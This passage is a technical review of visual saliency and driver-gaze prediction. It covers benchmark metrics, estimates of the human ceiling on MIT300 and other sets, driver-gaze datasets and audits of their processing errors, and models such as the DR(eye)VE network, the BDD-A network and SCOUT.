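The benchmark now derives these maps for any model submitted as a density. It scores other models' maps as submitted, so scores for the two kinds of entry aren't directly comparable. Clueify, which has no density on the leaderboard, has an AUC of 0.881 on MIT300, almost the same as DeepGaze IIE's 0.883, but an NSS of 1.49 against 2.53. Much of the NSS gap probably comes from the form of Clueify's map, because AUC depends only on the order of the map's values, while NSS also depends on their size.

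Smaller choices, including the file format, can also affect a model's score. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark changed several of the scoring rules used by its predecessor, which counted multiple fixations on the same pixel as one and resized maps that didn't match the picture's dimensions. Storing DeepGaze II's density with only 256 levels of grey lowered its AUC on MIT1003 from 0.884 to 0.879, a larger difference than the one between some adjacent models on the leaderboard.

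### Standings on MIT300

MIT300 is the best-known test set in the MIT/Tuebingen Saliency Benchmark, and the organisers keep its fixations secret so that nobody can train on them. The figures below for the centre bias and the 1998 model come from a copy of the benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300* from about 2022. The rest come from the paper by Kümmerer and colleagues that introduced DeepGaze MSDB.

| Predictor | IG | AUC | NSS | CC | KL | SIM |
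|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre bias | 0 | 0.783 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 1998 model, better implementation | – | 0.781 | 1.11 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| DeepGaze IIE | 1.07 | 0.883 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| DeepGaze MSDB | 1.25 | 0.894 | 2.74 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Other viewers, older estimate | 1.32 | 0.898 | 2.85 | – | – | – |

The 1998 model scores about the same as a blob in the middle of the image. A different implementation of the model has an AUC of only 0.543, so an old model's low score may be partly due to the code.

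The two DeepGaze models are close on AUC and further apart on information gain. AUC can't go above 1, and good models cluster near the highest achievable score. Information gain has no such limit, and equal increases in it mean equal improvements, so it is the better measure of how much models can still improve. That estimate also depends on the last row of the table.

### How to estimate the human ceiling

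No model can predict fixations perfectly, because people look at different things. Interobserver consistency estimates the best achievable score. Researchers leave out one viewer at a time, build a density from the other viewers' fixations, and score it on the fixations of the viewer left out. They then average the scores. With 15 viewers, each density is built from 14.

Strictly, the best possible prediction is the true density $p^*$, the one that an endless supply of viewers would reveal. Any other density $q$ has a lower expected score, by exactly its KL divergence from the truth:

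$$\sum_x p^*(x)\log q(x) = \sum_x p^*(x)\log p^*(x) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*, q)$$

A density built from 14 people is one such $q$. It will have gaps where nobody happened to look and bumps where one person did, so on average it scores below the true limit. A model that beats it hasn't become better than human beings at being human. It is simply closer to the true density than the estimate from the other viewers is, which means that researchers had put the ceiling too low. (A model that also knows where the same viewer has just looked, like DeepGaze3.5-VL, has extra information and a different limit.)

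By 2025, models had scored above the estimated human ceiling on several datasets. On COCO-Freeview, which has 10 viewers per picture, Kümmerer and colleagues reported 1.07 bits for DeepGaze MSDB and 0.87 for predictions from the other viewers. On DAEMONS, which has 200 viewers per picture, the other viewers still scored higher, with 1.35 bits to the model's 1.26, as would be expected if the low ceilings came from having too few viewers. The model also made obvious mistakes on some pictures, and Kümmerer and colleagues concluded that the standard way of estimating the ceiling might no longer be good enough.

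Building the density from all the viewers at once and scoring it on the same fixations inflates the score, because each fixation is predicted partly by the Gaussian placed on it. The benchmark treats the resulting score, 1.74 bits on MIT300, as an upper bound. On a sample of MIT1003, Agrawal and colleagues found that the inflation was 0.30 to 0.35 bits even with their improved method.

### The 2026 ceiling

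Agrawal and colleagues improved the estimate from other viewers with the variable-width mounds and the added general knowledge described in the first section. To set the widths, they start with an ordinary fixed-width density $\tilde p$, called the pilot, and use it to give every fixation $x_j$ its own width:

$$h_j = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\tilde p(x_j)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. Where the pilot density is four times as high, the mound is half as wide.

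They then mixed this density with three others:

$$p(x) = w_1\,p_{\text{viewers}}(x) + w_2\,p_{\text{centre}}(x) + w_3\,p_{\text{uniform}}(x) + w_4\,p_{\text{model}}(x)$$

The weights add up to one. The centre bias captures the viewing pattern common to all pictures. The uniform density gives every pixel the same small probability, in case someone looks where nobody else did. With a weight of 0.05, no fixation can score more than 4.3 bits below chance. The last component is DeepGaze MSDB, which bases its predictions on the kinds of thing people tend to look at in other pictures. A small sign that only two of 14 people fixated can therefore still get a sensible probability.

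For each picture, a computer searches for the widths and weights that best predict the viewers left out. The improvement over the benchmark's older method was largest where there were fewest viewers:

| Dataset | Viewers per picture | Median gain (bits) | Largest gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Freeview | 10 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| MIT1003 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| CAT2000 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| DAEMONS | 200 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

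The variable widths helped on all four datasets, including DAEMONS, so they do more than compensate for having few viewers. They helped most in pictures with both small and large objects, where no single width fits. Adding DeepGaze MSDB helped a lot on COCO-Freeview but only a little on DAEMONS.

On the benchmark's three test sets, the new ceilings are all above the best model:

| Test set | DeepGaze MSDB | Older ceiling | New ceiling |
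|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| CAT2000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| COCO-Freeview | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

All of these values are in bits above the centre bias. The model's scores for MIT300 and CAT2000 are slightly higher here than in the 2025 paper. On MIT300, the model fell from 95% of the ceiling to 87% because the estimate of the ceiling rose. The percentages for earlier DeepGaze models in the previous sections were also calculated from older ceilings, so they probably overstate how close those models were to human viewers.

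### Is the new ceiling circular?

The ceiling includes DeepGaze MSDB, one of the models measured against it, which seems odd. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the model adds information from other pictures and is never given the fixations it helps to predict. For each picture, they used a version that had not been trained on that picture. That version had still been trained on the same viewers' fixations on other pictures, so they also trained versions without the fixations of the viewer being predicted, which changed the result by only 0.014 bits. Even without the model, the variable widths raise the ceiling.

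This answers the objection that the ceiling unfairly uses the test data through the model. A subtler problem is that the search can give DeepGaze MSDB all of the weight, as it did for some pictures. For those pictures, the "human" density is the model's own prediction, so the model can't fall short of it. The method practically guarantees that DeepGaze MSDB won't beat the ceiling, so the fact that it no longer does isn't evidence of anything. The size of the gap is more informative because it measures how much the prediction improves when one also knows where other people looked in the same picture. On MIT300, that improvement is 0.19 bits.

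The ceiling will also move whenever someone adds a better model to the mixture. Agrawal and colleagues think it should, since the ceiling is an estimate that ought to improve. That seems right, but it means that a figure such as "87% of human performance" needs a date and a method.

Another concern is that the ceiling may be a little too high, because they chose the settings for each picture using the same left-out fixations on which they report the score. With 10 or 15 viewers, even five adjustable numbers per picture could fit some noise. Choosing settings picture by picture contributed the least of the three improvements on average, so fitting noise is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

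Whether one leaves out a single fixation or a whole viewer at a time makes less difference. Leaving out a fixation estimates how well one can predict another fixation from a known group of people. On the MIT1003 sample, this gave 2.25 bits above a uniform density, against 2.22 for leaving out a viewer. Leaving out a viewer is the stricter test, and the relevant one for a model that has to work on new people.

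### Video has more room for improvement

The estimated ceiling changed most on LEDOV, a set of 538 videos that 32 people watched. The usual method put the ceiling at 2.00 bits, and UniformerSal, one of the best models on that dataset, scored 1.91, so the problem looked nearly solved. The new method raised the ceiling to 3.05 bits.

Agrawal and colleagues write that the model misses more than half of the explainable information, but on these figures it misses 1.14 of 3.05 bits, or 37%. The share would exceed half only if they measured from a baseline worth about 0.8 bits or more, such as a strong centre bias. Either way, the old estimate hid most of the gap.

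The video ceiling is also less certain than the ceilings for photographs. Each frame is so brief that a viewer contributes only about 30 milliseconds of gaze, often a single point. The estimate therefore relies more on UniformerSal to fill in the rest, and tuning the settings on so few points could inflate it more. The direction of the change is believable, since a fixed-width density from some 30 points per frame is bound to be poor, but the exact figure of 3.05 is less trustworthy.

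### What the best model still misses

A better ceiling also changes which mistakes researchers can find. Agrawal and colleagues locate these mistakes by multiplying the human density at each place by the logarithm of the ratio of human density to model density. The result is large where many people looked but the model's density was low.

When Kümmerer and colleagues searched in 2025 for the pictures DeepGaze MSDB predicted worst, using the old ceiling, they found losses of 0.2 to 0.35 bits per fixation. With the new ceiling, the six worst pictures were different, and the losses were 0.84 to 1.0 bits. A loss of 1 bit means that the human density gave the fixated places twice the probability the model did. In these six pictures, described in the previous section, the model had trouble with paintings, context and meaningful text. Six pictures are too few to show how common each kind of failure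 is, but context and text both require an understanding of the scene that DeepGaze MSDB seems to lack.

Agrawal and colleagues note that strong saliency models exist mainly for free viewing of natural scenes. They say that driving, radiology and pathology have no comparably effective model to add to the mixture. A ceiling for drivers' gaze therefore has to rely mostly on recordings of other drivers, and in that case they recommend tuning the widths for each image as the most important improvement.

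## How is drivers' gaze recorded, and what do the recordings miss?

Researchers record drivers' gaze mainly by having people wear eye-tracking glasses while driving a real car or by tracking their eyes as they watch driving video in a laboratory. Drivers on the road have to follow a route and avoid crashes, but only one person's gaze is recorded for each moment because nobody else sees exactly the same scene. In a laboratory, any number of people can watch the same video, including video of events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in traffic. But they don't steer, and they can only look at what the camera filmed.

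### The main datasets

*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes DR(eye)VE, the best-known on-road dataset. Eight people made 74 five-minute recordings while driving in towns, in the countryside and on motorways, by day and night. They wore eye-tracking glasses that tracked their pupils 60 times a second and filmed the view in front of their heads, while a camera on the car's roof filmed a wider and steadier view. Another on-road dataset, LBW ("Look Both Ways"), has 28 drivers but only five frames a second, with one gaze point per frame.

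Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the dataset BDD-A in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*. Most driving is following a lane or another car, so they selected dashcam clips of drivers braking on busy streets. Each clip runs from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it. Viewers in the laboratory imagined they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have corrected or warned the student.

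The DADA-2000 dataset (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2019, *DADA*) contains 2,000 accident videos gathered from existing datasets and video websites. Viewers watched the videos in batches of 40, grouped as far as possible by accident type. Someone who has just watched several cars hit motorbikes probably starts looking out for motorbikes, so these viewers may have noticed some dangers sooner than a real driver would.

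In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues recorded people's gaze as they watched DR(eye)VE's road videos with their heads in a chin rest. About 30% of the gaze data comes from altered conditions, such as blurred or upside-down video. The Focus100 dataset, which Palmer, Palasek and Abdelkawy (2026) introduced in *Beyond Scanpaths*, includes each viewer's raw gaze, whereas several earlier datasets released gaze only as merged maps.

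Simulators are a compromise because they let people drive without the risk of getting hurt. In *DriverGaze360*, Govil, Stricker and Rambach used one to record drivers' gaze all the way around the car.

The table gives the main differences. The frame counts for LBW, BDD-A and MAAD come from an audit by Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*.

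| Dataset | Setting | Task | Frames | People | Viewers per clip | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE | Road | Drive | 555,000 | 8 | 1 | Ordinary driving |
| LBW | Road | Drive | 122,000 | 28 | 1 | Ordinary driving, light traffic |
| BDD-A | Laboratory | Act as driving instructor | 405,000 | 45 | At least 4 | Braking |
| DADA-2000 | Laboratory | Imagine driving | 658,000 | 20 | At least 5 | Accidents |
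| MAAD | Laboratory | Supervise a self-driving car | 794,000, including altered copies | 23 | 1–11 | DR(eye)VE's drives |
| Focus100 | Laboratory | Press a key when a hazard develops | 60,000 | 30 | 7–12 | Ordinary driving with hazards, no crashes |
| DriverGaze360 | Simulator | Drive | About 1 million | 19 | 1 | Ordinary driving and staged near misses |

### Is laboratory gaze good enough?

Xia and colleagues argue that laboratory recordings have advantages besides convenience. An eye tracker in a car records one place at a time, even if the driver is covertly attending to several, and it also records irrelevant glances at trees and buildings. Merging the gaze of several laboratory viewers produces a map that covers more of the important things and gives less weight to irrelevant glances.

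Xia and colleagues showed 200 clips from DR(eye)VE to people in the laboratory. The resulting gaze maps covered more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the maps recorded on the road. The researchers then asked 32 people online which map was closer to where a good driver would look. The respondents chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 comparisons.

That result supports using laboratory gaze as a guide to what matters on the road. It is weaker evidence that people watching a video look where drivers do, because the question was about where a good driver *should* look. The laboratory maps also combined several people's gaze, and the on-road maps contained processing errors that other researchers later documented.

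*CoCAtt* (2021), which introduced a simulator dataset, calls BDD-A's gaze data less credible because the viewers were not driving. A survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), gives an example from BDD-A in which the gaze map misses an oncoming vehicle that deserved attention. The survey warns that such data may be inadequate for training models of safety-critical attention.

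### From glances to gaze maps in DR(eye)VE

The camera on the glasses moves with the driver's head, so Palazzi and colleagues transferred each gaze point to the steadier video from the roof camera. They then merged the points into one gaze map per frame. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) re-examined this process in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze Allocation* and found errors at every stage.

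The first processing step is to match each frame from the glasses with the roof-camera frame from the same moment. In five minutes the glasses recorded 9,000 frames and the roof camera 7,500, and neither video had timestamps. The original matching was consistent with spreading the frames evenly, which assumes that both cameras started and stopped together, but often they hadn't. Kotseruba and Tsotsos realigned the videos by hand, using events visible in both, such as a traffic light changing or a wiper moving. Most videos were out by about 7 frames, and 10% by more than a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in a second, so a driver's glance at a cyclist could be mapped to something else.

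Software then has to work out where the cyclist is in the roof camera's picture. It looks for distinctive details that appear in both pictures, such as the corner of a window, and discards pairs that don't fit with the rest. From the remaining pairs it calculates a homography, a 3-by-3 matrix $H$ that converts positions in one picture into positions in the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

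Here $(x, y)$ is the gaze point in the glasses' picture, and $(u/w,\, v/w)$ is the same point in the roof camera's picture. For two cameras in different places, this conversion is exact only if everything in view lies on one flat surface. Palazzi and colleagues acknowledge that street scenes don't meet this condition, but report that in their checks the projected objects always landed in the correct position.

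The later audit, by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, found that the method is usually accurate, with a median error of at most 20 pixels for most videos in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. However, over 13% of the frames they tested contained outliers, and half of those outliers were more than 200 pixels off. Errors were larger at night, in rain and towards the edges of the picture. The method is least reliable when drivers turn their heads to check for other traffic, such as on a side road, because the glasses' picture can blur and overlap less with the roof camera's, which leaves fewer details to match.

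Blinks and saccades made up 27% of the gaze data and should have been excluded, because people see very little during either. A quick look down at the speedometer, for example, could leave a vertical trail of points across the road. Kotseruba and Tsotsos kept only the fixations.

About 3% of fixations were on things the roof camera could not film, such as the speedometer, mirrors or passengers. The original processing could record a glance at the mirror as a glance at a building behind it. The new version leaves out fixations inside the car that have nothing to do with the road scene.

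Looks through the side windows are harder to correct, because the driver is often looking at something outside the frame. The original maps either put these looks in arbitrary places or were blank. Kotseruba and Tsotsos moved them to the edge of the frame, keeping their direction and height. If a driver looked left at a cyclist outside the frame, the corrected map shows the look to the left, but the cyclist is still missing from the picture.

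### What pooling over one second does

The last stage is to turn the points into a map. A single driver produces only a few gaze points per frame, and sometimes none. Palazzi and colleagues therefore pooled the points from 25 frames, or one second, centred on the frame in question:

$$F_t(x) = \max_{-12 \le i \le 12} \mathcal{N}(x;\; H_i\,p_i,\; \Sigma)$$

Here $p_i$ is the gaze point recorded $i$ frames before or after frame $t$, and $H_i$ moves it to the corresponding position in frame $t$. $\mathcal{N}$ is the same Gaussian mound as in a fixation density, and $\Sigma$ sets its width. The map is then rescaled so that its values add up to one.

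Palazzi and colleagues took the maximum so that brief glances, for example at a traffic light, would still count. But this discards most of the information about how long the driver looked. If the driver looks at the car ahead for 20 frames and at a traffic light for 5, the maximum gives both the same peak, while an average would make the car's peak about four times as high. A single point from a saccade also gets the same peak, so leaving saccades in distorts the result more than it would with an average.

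The pooled map for a frame also includes glances from up to half a second later. Some may be responses to things that had not yet appeared, and a model cannot predict those glances from the frames it has seen.

The car and everything around it keep moving during that second. The original processing used another homography to compensate. Its median error was no more than 10 pixels, but outliers exceeded 100 pixels, and at night most exceeded 200. The corrected version can follow a moving car because it uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. It then marks the fixated places and blurs them all at once, without taking a maximum.

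### How the corrections changed the scores

The corrections changed models' scores considerably. When Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained and tested ViNet, a model of gaze in video, on the corrected data, its KL divergence improved from 1.81 to 1.21 and its correlation from 0.54 to 0.66. NSS fell for every model in their results, including from 2.34 to 1.99 for ViNet, although they write that every model improved on every metric. They also changed how they blurred the human maps, which can alter scores by itself, so the better KL and correlation scores may not come entirely from removing errors.

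DR(eye)VE's scoring code was unreliable too. It could give a KL divergence of −0.03 instead of 0 for two identical images. With more reliable code, the score of DR(eye)VE's own model on the original maps changed from 1.59 to 2.63. Interpreting a KL score for this dataset therefore requires knowing which maps and which code produced it.

### The same roads, seen by drivers and by viewers

MAAD reuses DR(eye)VE's videos, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos could compare the drivers' gaze with that of people watching the videos in a laboratory. The two were similar when the car had right of way. When it had to yield, the drivers' gaze also clustered at the left and right edges of the frame, as they looked at the side mirrors or out of the side windows, and the viewers looked more towards the middle. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the intersecting road, while the viewers watched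 the centre of the frame or passing vehicles. Gaze differed in a similar way during lane changes.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute this mainly to the cameras' limited field of view. None of the cameras in the four datasets they examined (DR(eye)VE, LBW, BDD-A and MAAD) covers more than 120 degrees horizontally, while human vision covers about 200. A person watching the footage in a laboratory cannot lean forward to see down a side road and may not see an approaching car until it enters the frame.

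That explanation is convincing for the side windows and mirrors, but the comparison doesn't separate it from other possible causes. The viewers also had no control of the car, may not have known where it was about to turn, and faced no danger if they missed something. A wider screen would solve only the problem of the limited view. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also recommend giving laboratory viewers the same instructions as the drivers.

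Palmer and colleagues defend the use of gaze recorded in the laboratory by citing research that found that the spread of gaze differed only modestly between watching hazard videos and driving a simulator. They add that these recordings can distinguish expert from novice drivers. Both points are compatible with the comparison above. Drivers spend little of their time yielding, so a large difference at junctions could change the average only slightly.

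### Turns and lane changes are rare

Turns and lane changes take up less than 7% of DR(eye)VE's frames. Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted 1.8% for right turns, 1.6% for left turns and 1.7% for lane changes in each direction. Yielding is also uncommon. By their later count, the drivers yielded at 159 of 856 intersections (including motorway ramps).

The other datasets in the audit don't fill the gap. Nearly half of BDD-A's frames show the car slowing down, but less than 7% show turns or lane changes, and many clips end before the junction or in the middle of the turn. About 37% of its videos also have problems such as blur, reflections or obstructions. LBW has a similar share of turns and lane changes, and it is missing 32–35% of the frames from those episodes, compared with 16–19% when the driver is only speeding up or slowing down. Turns make up about 14% of Focus100's frames, but its camera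 covers only 52 degrees, so much of what a turning driver would check is out of view.

### What a model can learn from these recordings

In 81% of DR(eye)VE's frames, the driver is keeping a steady speed and lane, speeding up or standing still. Drivers keeping a steady speed and lane mostly look at the car ahead or at the vanishing point, where the road seems to meet the horizon. Both are usually visible, so a model can learn this pattern well. But a model can also do well on most of the data by learning only to find the vanishing point, and Xia and colleagues report that models trained on DR(eye)VE tend to learn only this.

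One possible remedy is to give extra weight in training to frames in which drivers looked somewhere unusual. Palazzi and colleagues identified these as frames whose gaze map had a correlation below 0.3 with the video's average map. Such frames made up about 20% of the dataset. In some, drivers were preparing to turn or overtake, but others showed drivers looking at advertisements or contained measurement errors. Giving them all extra weight would therefore train a model on some distraction and noise as well as useful glances.

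The main difficulty at junctions is that the reason for a glance is often missing from the video. Only 27% of the yielding, turning and lane-changing episodes in DR(eye)VE involved another vehicle that might have got in the way. In the rest, drivers were checking an empty road because of the manoeuvre they were about to make. A model might learn that drivers who slow down near a junction tend to look sideways, but it cannot learn which details of a side road matter if that road is out of frame. It also may not be able to infer from the video which way the driver intends to go.

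Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that adding more turns to the training data would probably not be enough. They found no statistically significant correlation between how common a situation was and how well models predicted gaze in it, but a test with so few categories of situation could easily miss a real effect. Their argument about scenery outside the camera's view is stronger, because more recordings with the same narrow camera would still leave it out.

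Laboratory data can hide this problem. Models' scores for yielding and for having right of way are closer together in BDD-A than in DR(eye)VE. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect this is because the BDD-A viewers didn't check the side roads either. If so, a model can score well by ignoring side roads as the viewers did, which would be dangerous for a driver.

### Recording the whole surroundings

DriverGaze360 shows the full 360 degrees around a simulated car, so drivers' glances don't fall outside the picture. Govil and colleagues seated people at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three large screens, with two smaller displays as rear-view mirrors. When someone checks a mirror while turning, the gaze map shows what they saw behind them. The scenes also contained visual markers at known positions, which should make it easier to transfer gaze from the glasses to the scene than it is on a dark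 street.

Rear-view glances made up 6% of the gaze data, within the 5–10% that earlier studies reported for real driving. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people checked behind them when they would have on the road. Each frame still has gaze from only one driver, and Govil and colleagues also pool gaze over 30 frames, or one second. Palazzi and colleagues had decided against a simulator because earlier research found that controlled experiments demand less mental effort than real driving. Govil and colleagues found no surround-view gaze dataset from real roads, so they used DADA-2000's narrower videos to test their model on real traffic.

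## How do models predict a driver's gaze?

Most models of drivers' gaze take about half a second of video from a forward-facing camera and output a gaze map for the last frame. Many have the same kind of encoder and decoder as models for photographs, but driving adds motion, which can come from the car, the things around it, or both. Drivers also have tasks, such as giving way to a cyclist, and a route to follow, so they may look down an empty side road only because they are about to turn into it.

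Motion is visible in the video, so a network can learn from examples how it affects gaze. Palazzi and colleagues averaged DR(eye)VE's gaze maps for different speeds. Drivers looked all around the scene when the car was nearly stationary, and focused increasingly on the vanishing point as it sped up. Palazzi and colleagues suggest that many of the things worth noticing first appear near that point, and that drivers can then track them with peripheral vision. Drivers often didn't look directly at oncoming cars or people on the pavement, so a model that highlighted every road user would predict their gaze badly.

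The driver's task and route are harder to account for, because a road-facing camera does not record what the driver intends to do. Early networks had to infer this from the images, but some later ones receive it as an extra input.

### The DR(eye)VE network

In 2017, Palazzi and colleagues built a network with three branches that have the same structure. One receives colour frames, another receives optical flow, and the third receives a segmentation, in which a separate program has labelled every pixel as road, vehicle, person or one of 16 other classes.

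Each branch processes 16 frames, or about 0.65 seconds, with three-dimensional convolutions. These slide a small filter across the picture and through time, so the filter can respond to motion, such as an edge moving left. The branch makes a rough map from frames shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, then sharpens it using the last frame. The network then adds the three branches' maps and rescales the total to sum to one.

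One of the rival models learned to predict little more than the average training map. Its predictions had a KL divergence of only 0.11 from that map. To avoid this, Palazzi and colleagues also trained each branch on random crops covering less than a quarter of the frame, in which the vanishing point could be anywhere.

They tested the network on all the test frames and on "acting" frames, in which the driver looked away from the usual place for a reason connected with driving:

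| Predictor | CC, all frames | KL, all frames | CC, acting | KL, acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training map | 0.51 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 2.35 |
| Colour branch only | 0.55 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 1.83 |
| All three branches | 0.56 | 1.40 | 0.41 | 1.80 |

These scores come from DR(eye)VE's original maps, so they are not comparable with scores on the corrected maps later in this section.

The network beat the average map modestly overall and by much more on the acting frames. The gap on the acting frames slightly overstates the network's advantage, because Palazzi and colleagues had selected those frames for being unlike the average map. Nearly all of the network's performance came from the colour branch. Optical flow helped slightly, mostly on the acting frames, and adding segmentation to the other two lowered the overall KL divergence only from 1.399 to 1.398.

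Palazzi and colleagues also asked 50 people with driving experience to watch short clips that were sharp around the gaze location and blurred elsewhere. The gaze came from the driver, the network or the average map, and viewers judged whether it was a human driver's. They were correct about 55% of the time. The network's gaze therefore looked plausible, but a glance can look plausible even if a driver wouldn't have made it at that moment.

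### The BDD-A network

Xia and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next. As in DeepGaze I, a fixed AlexNet supplies the features. A small trainable network reduces the 256 features for each part of the frame to 8. The recurrent part combines these with its memory and predicts the probability that the driver is looking at each cell of a 64-by-36 grid.

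Their main idea was to change how often the network sees each training frame. For every frame, they calculated the KL divergence between its gaze map and the average map of the same clip. When everyone is watching the car ahead, this value is low. It rises when viewers turn to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Xia and colleagues then drew the training frames like this:

1. Frames with a divergence below 1 came up occasionally, so that the network still learned about ordinary driving.
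2. Between 1 and 3, the rarer a value was, the more often frames with that value came up, until all values in this range were equally common.
3. Above 3, the weight stopped rising, so that the network wouldn't overfit to a few extreme frames.

They also limited the weight of the first second and last half-second of each clip, when the break between clips might have distracted viewers.

| Predictor | KL, all frames | CC, all frames | KL, unusual frames | CC, unusual frames |
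|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training map | 1.50 | 0.46 | 1.87 | 0.36 |
| Image model retrained on BDD-A | 1.41 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 0.39 |
| BDD-A network, equal sampling | 1.24 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 0.41 |
| BDD-A network, weighted sampling | 1.24 | 0.59 | 1.67 | 0.44 |

As intended, the weighting helped most on unusual frames, here those with a divergence above 2. But the effect was small, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap on every measure in the table. Most of the improvement over the average map came from the network and its training data.

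A test with pedestrians is more informative about what the network had learned. Human viewers had looked at 33% of the pedestrians that an object detector found. If the network highlighted pedestrians indiscriminately, viewers would have looked at about 33% of those it highlighted. They had looked at 48%, with a confidence interval of 42% to 55%. The network had therefore learned something about which pedestrians matter to a driver, although viewers had not looked at about half of the ones it highlighted.

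Xia and colleagues also showed 20 people the network's maps next to the human maps from the laboratory and asked which was closer to where a good driver would look. The participants chose the network's map in 41% of 462 comparisons, not far below the 50% expected if they had no preference.

After some extra training on in-lab gaze for 200 DR(eye)VE clips, the network also predicted the original drivers' gaze maps, recorded on the road, about as well as the DR(eye)VE network did. Its KL divergence was slightly better (1.72 against 1.76) and its correlation slightly worse (0.51 against 0.54). In-lab gaze is evidently good enough for learning about routine driving, though not necessarily about junctions.

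### Does a driving model need to be made for driving?

Kotseruba and Tsotsos ran general saliency models and driving models on their corrected version of DR(eye)VE. They tested several models both as released and after training on this dataset.

| Model | Made for | Trained on DR(eye)VE | KL | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze II | Photographs | No | 2.52 | 0.30 |
| UNISAL | Photographs and video | No | 2.16 | 0.54 |
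| ViNet | Video | No | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| ViNet | Video | Yes | 1.21 | 0.66 |
| CDNN | Driving | No | 4.22 | 0.44 |
| CDNN | Driving | Yes | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| BDD-A network | Driving | No | 2.07 | 0.57 |
| BDD-A network | Driving | Yes | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| DR(eye)VE network | Driving | Yes | 2.13 | 0.67 |

Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that general models, especially those built for photographs, transfer poorly to driving but can match or beat specialised models once trained on driving data. ViNet had the best KL divergence in the benchmark, while ADA, a driving model, had the best correlation at 0.68.

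The table also shows that driving models can transfer poorly to other driving data. Before CDNN was trained on DR(eye)VE, its KL divergence was far worse than DeepGaze II's, and the training cut it by more than half. Training on suitable recordings seems to matter more than designing a model for driving. ViNet lacks the DR(eye)VE network's optical flow and segmentation, as well as the BDD-A network's weighted sampling.

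Kotseruba and Tsotsos then divided the test frames by what the driver was doing. Every model did worse during turns and lane changes than when the driver kept a steady speed and lane. ViNet's KL divergence rose from 0.96 to 1.76, and the DR(eye)VE network's from 1.58 to 4.18. When drivers had to yield at a junction without traffic lights, the DR(eye)VE network's divergence was 7.68, compared with 2.30 when they had right of way. The driver was often looking near the edge of the frame, where the model had put almost no probability.

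Gaze was also hard to predict in frames where the car had stopped, because a driver waiting at a red light can look at almost anything.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos later found the same pattern in models trained on BDD-A and LBW.

### SCOUT: telling the model what the driver is doing

A car often has information about the driver's actions that the video lacks. Some of the first models of drivers' gaze used the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. Others multiplied their predictions by an average gaze map for the car's rate of turning. SCOUT, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos introduced with their benchmark, gives this kind of information to a deep network.

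Its video encoder, which comes from a network trained to recognise actions, turns 16 frames into features at four levels of detail. A second input describes the driver's situation:

- the current action, including speed, acceleration and any turn or lane change;
- the local context, meaning the next turn or lane change, the distance to the next intersection and whether the driver must yield there;
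- the global context, meaning the weather, the time of day and the type of area.

SCOUT combines the two inputs through cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the driver's situation, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the video features. The number $d$ is the length of each query, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose the driver is 20 metres from a junction, must yield and will turn left. The network compares the query for this situation with the key for each part of the picture. If the road on the left scores 2 and two other regions score 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weighted average of the values therefore comes mostly from the road on the left. The decoder combines this average with the remaining video features to make the gaze map.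 The network learns during training which parts of the picture go with which situation.

SCOUT improved on the best earlier results in the benchmark by 24% on KL divergence and 89% on NSS. But much of this gain came from the new video network. Without any information about the driver's situation, SCOUT was still 11% better on KL divergence and 76% better on NSS.

The NSS figure is also hard to reconcile with the other scores. On the same recordings, SCOUT without labels had an NSS of 3.89 and the trained ViNet 1.99, yet ViNet had the higher correlation (0.66 against 0.63). Both measures reward a map for high values where the driver looked, so a model that scores higher on one should usually score higher on the other. When Palmer and colleagues tested the two models on Focus100, ViNet had the higher NSS. The near doubling may therefore be partly due to how the benchmark calculated NSS. The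 gains in KL divergence are smaller and more believable.

People made SCOUT's labels by going through the videos by hand, so a car can't produce them itself. *SCOUT+* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) replaces these labels with a street map. The program matches the car's GPS position to a road, cuts out a square of the map that extends 100 metres from the car in each direction, and rotates it so that the car is heading upwards. A small network encodes this picture of white roads on a black background, and cross-attention combines the result with the video.

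The KL divergences below are all for the same corrected DR(eye)VE recordings, so lower numbers do mean better predictions:

| Situation | ViNet | SCOUT, no labels | SCOUT, labels | SCOUT+, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Steady speed and lane | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Turn or lane change | 1.76 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Turn or lane change while speeding up or slowing down | 2.08 | 1.99 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
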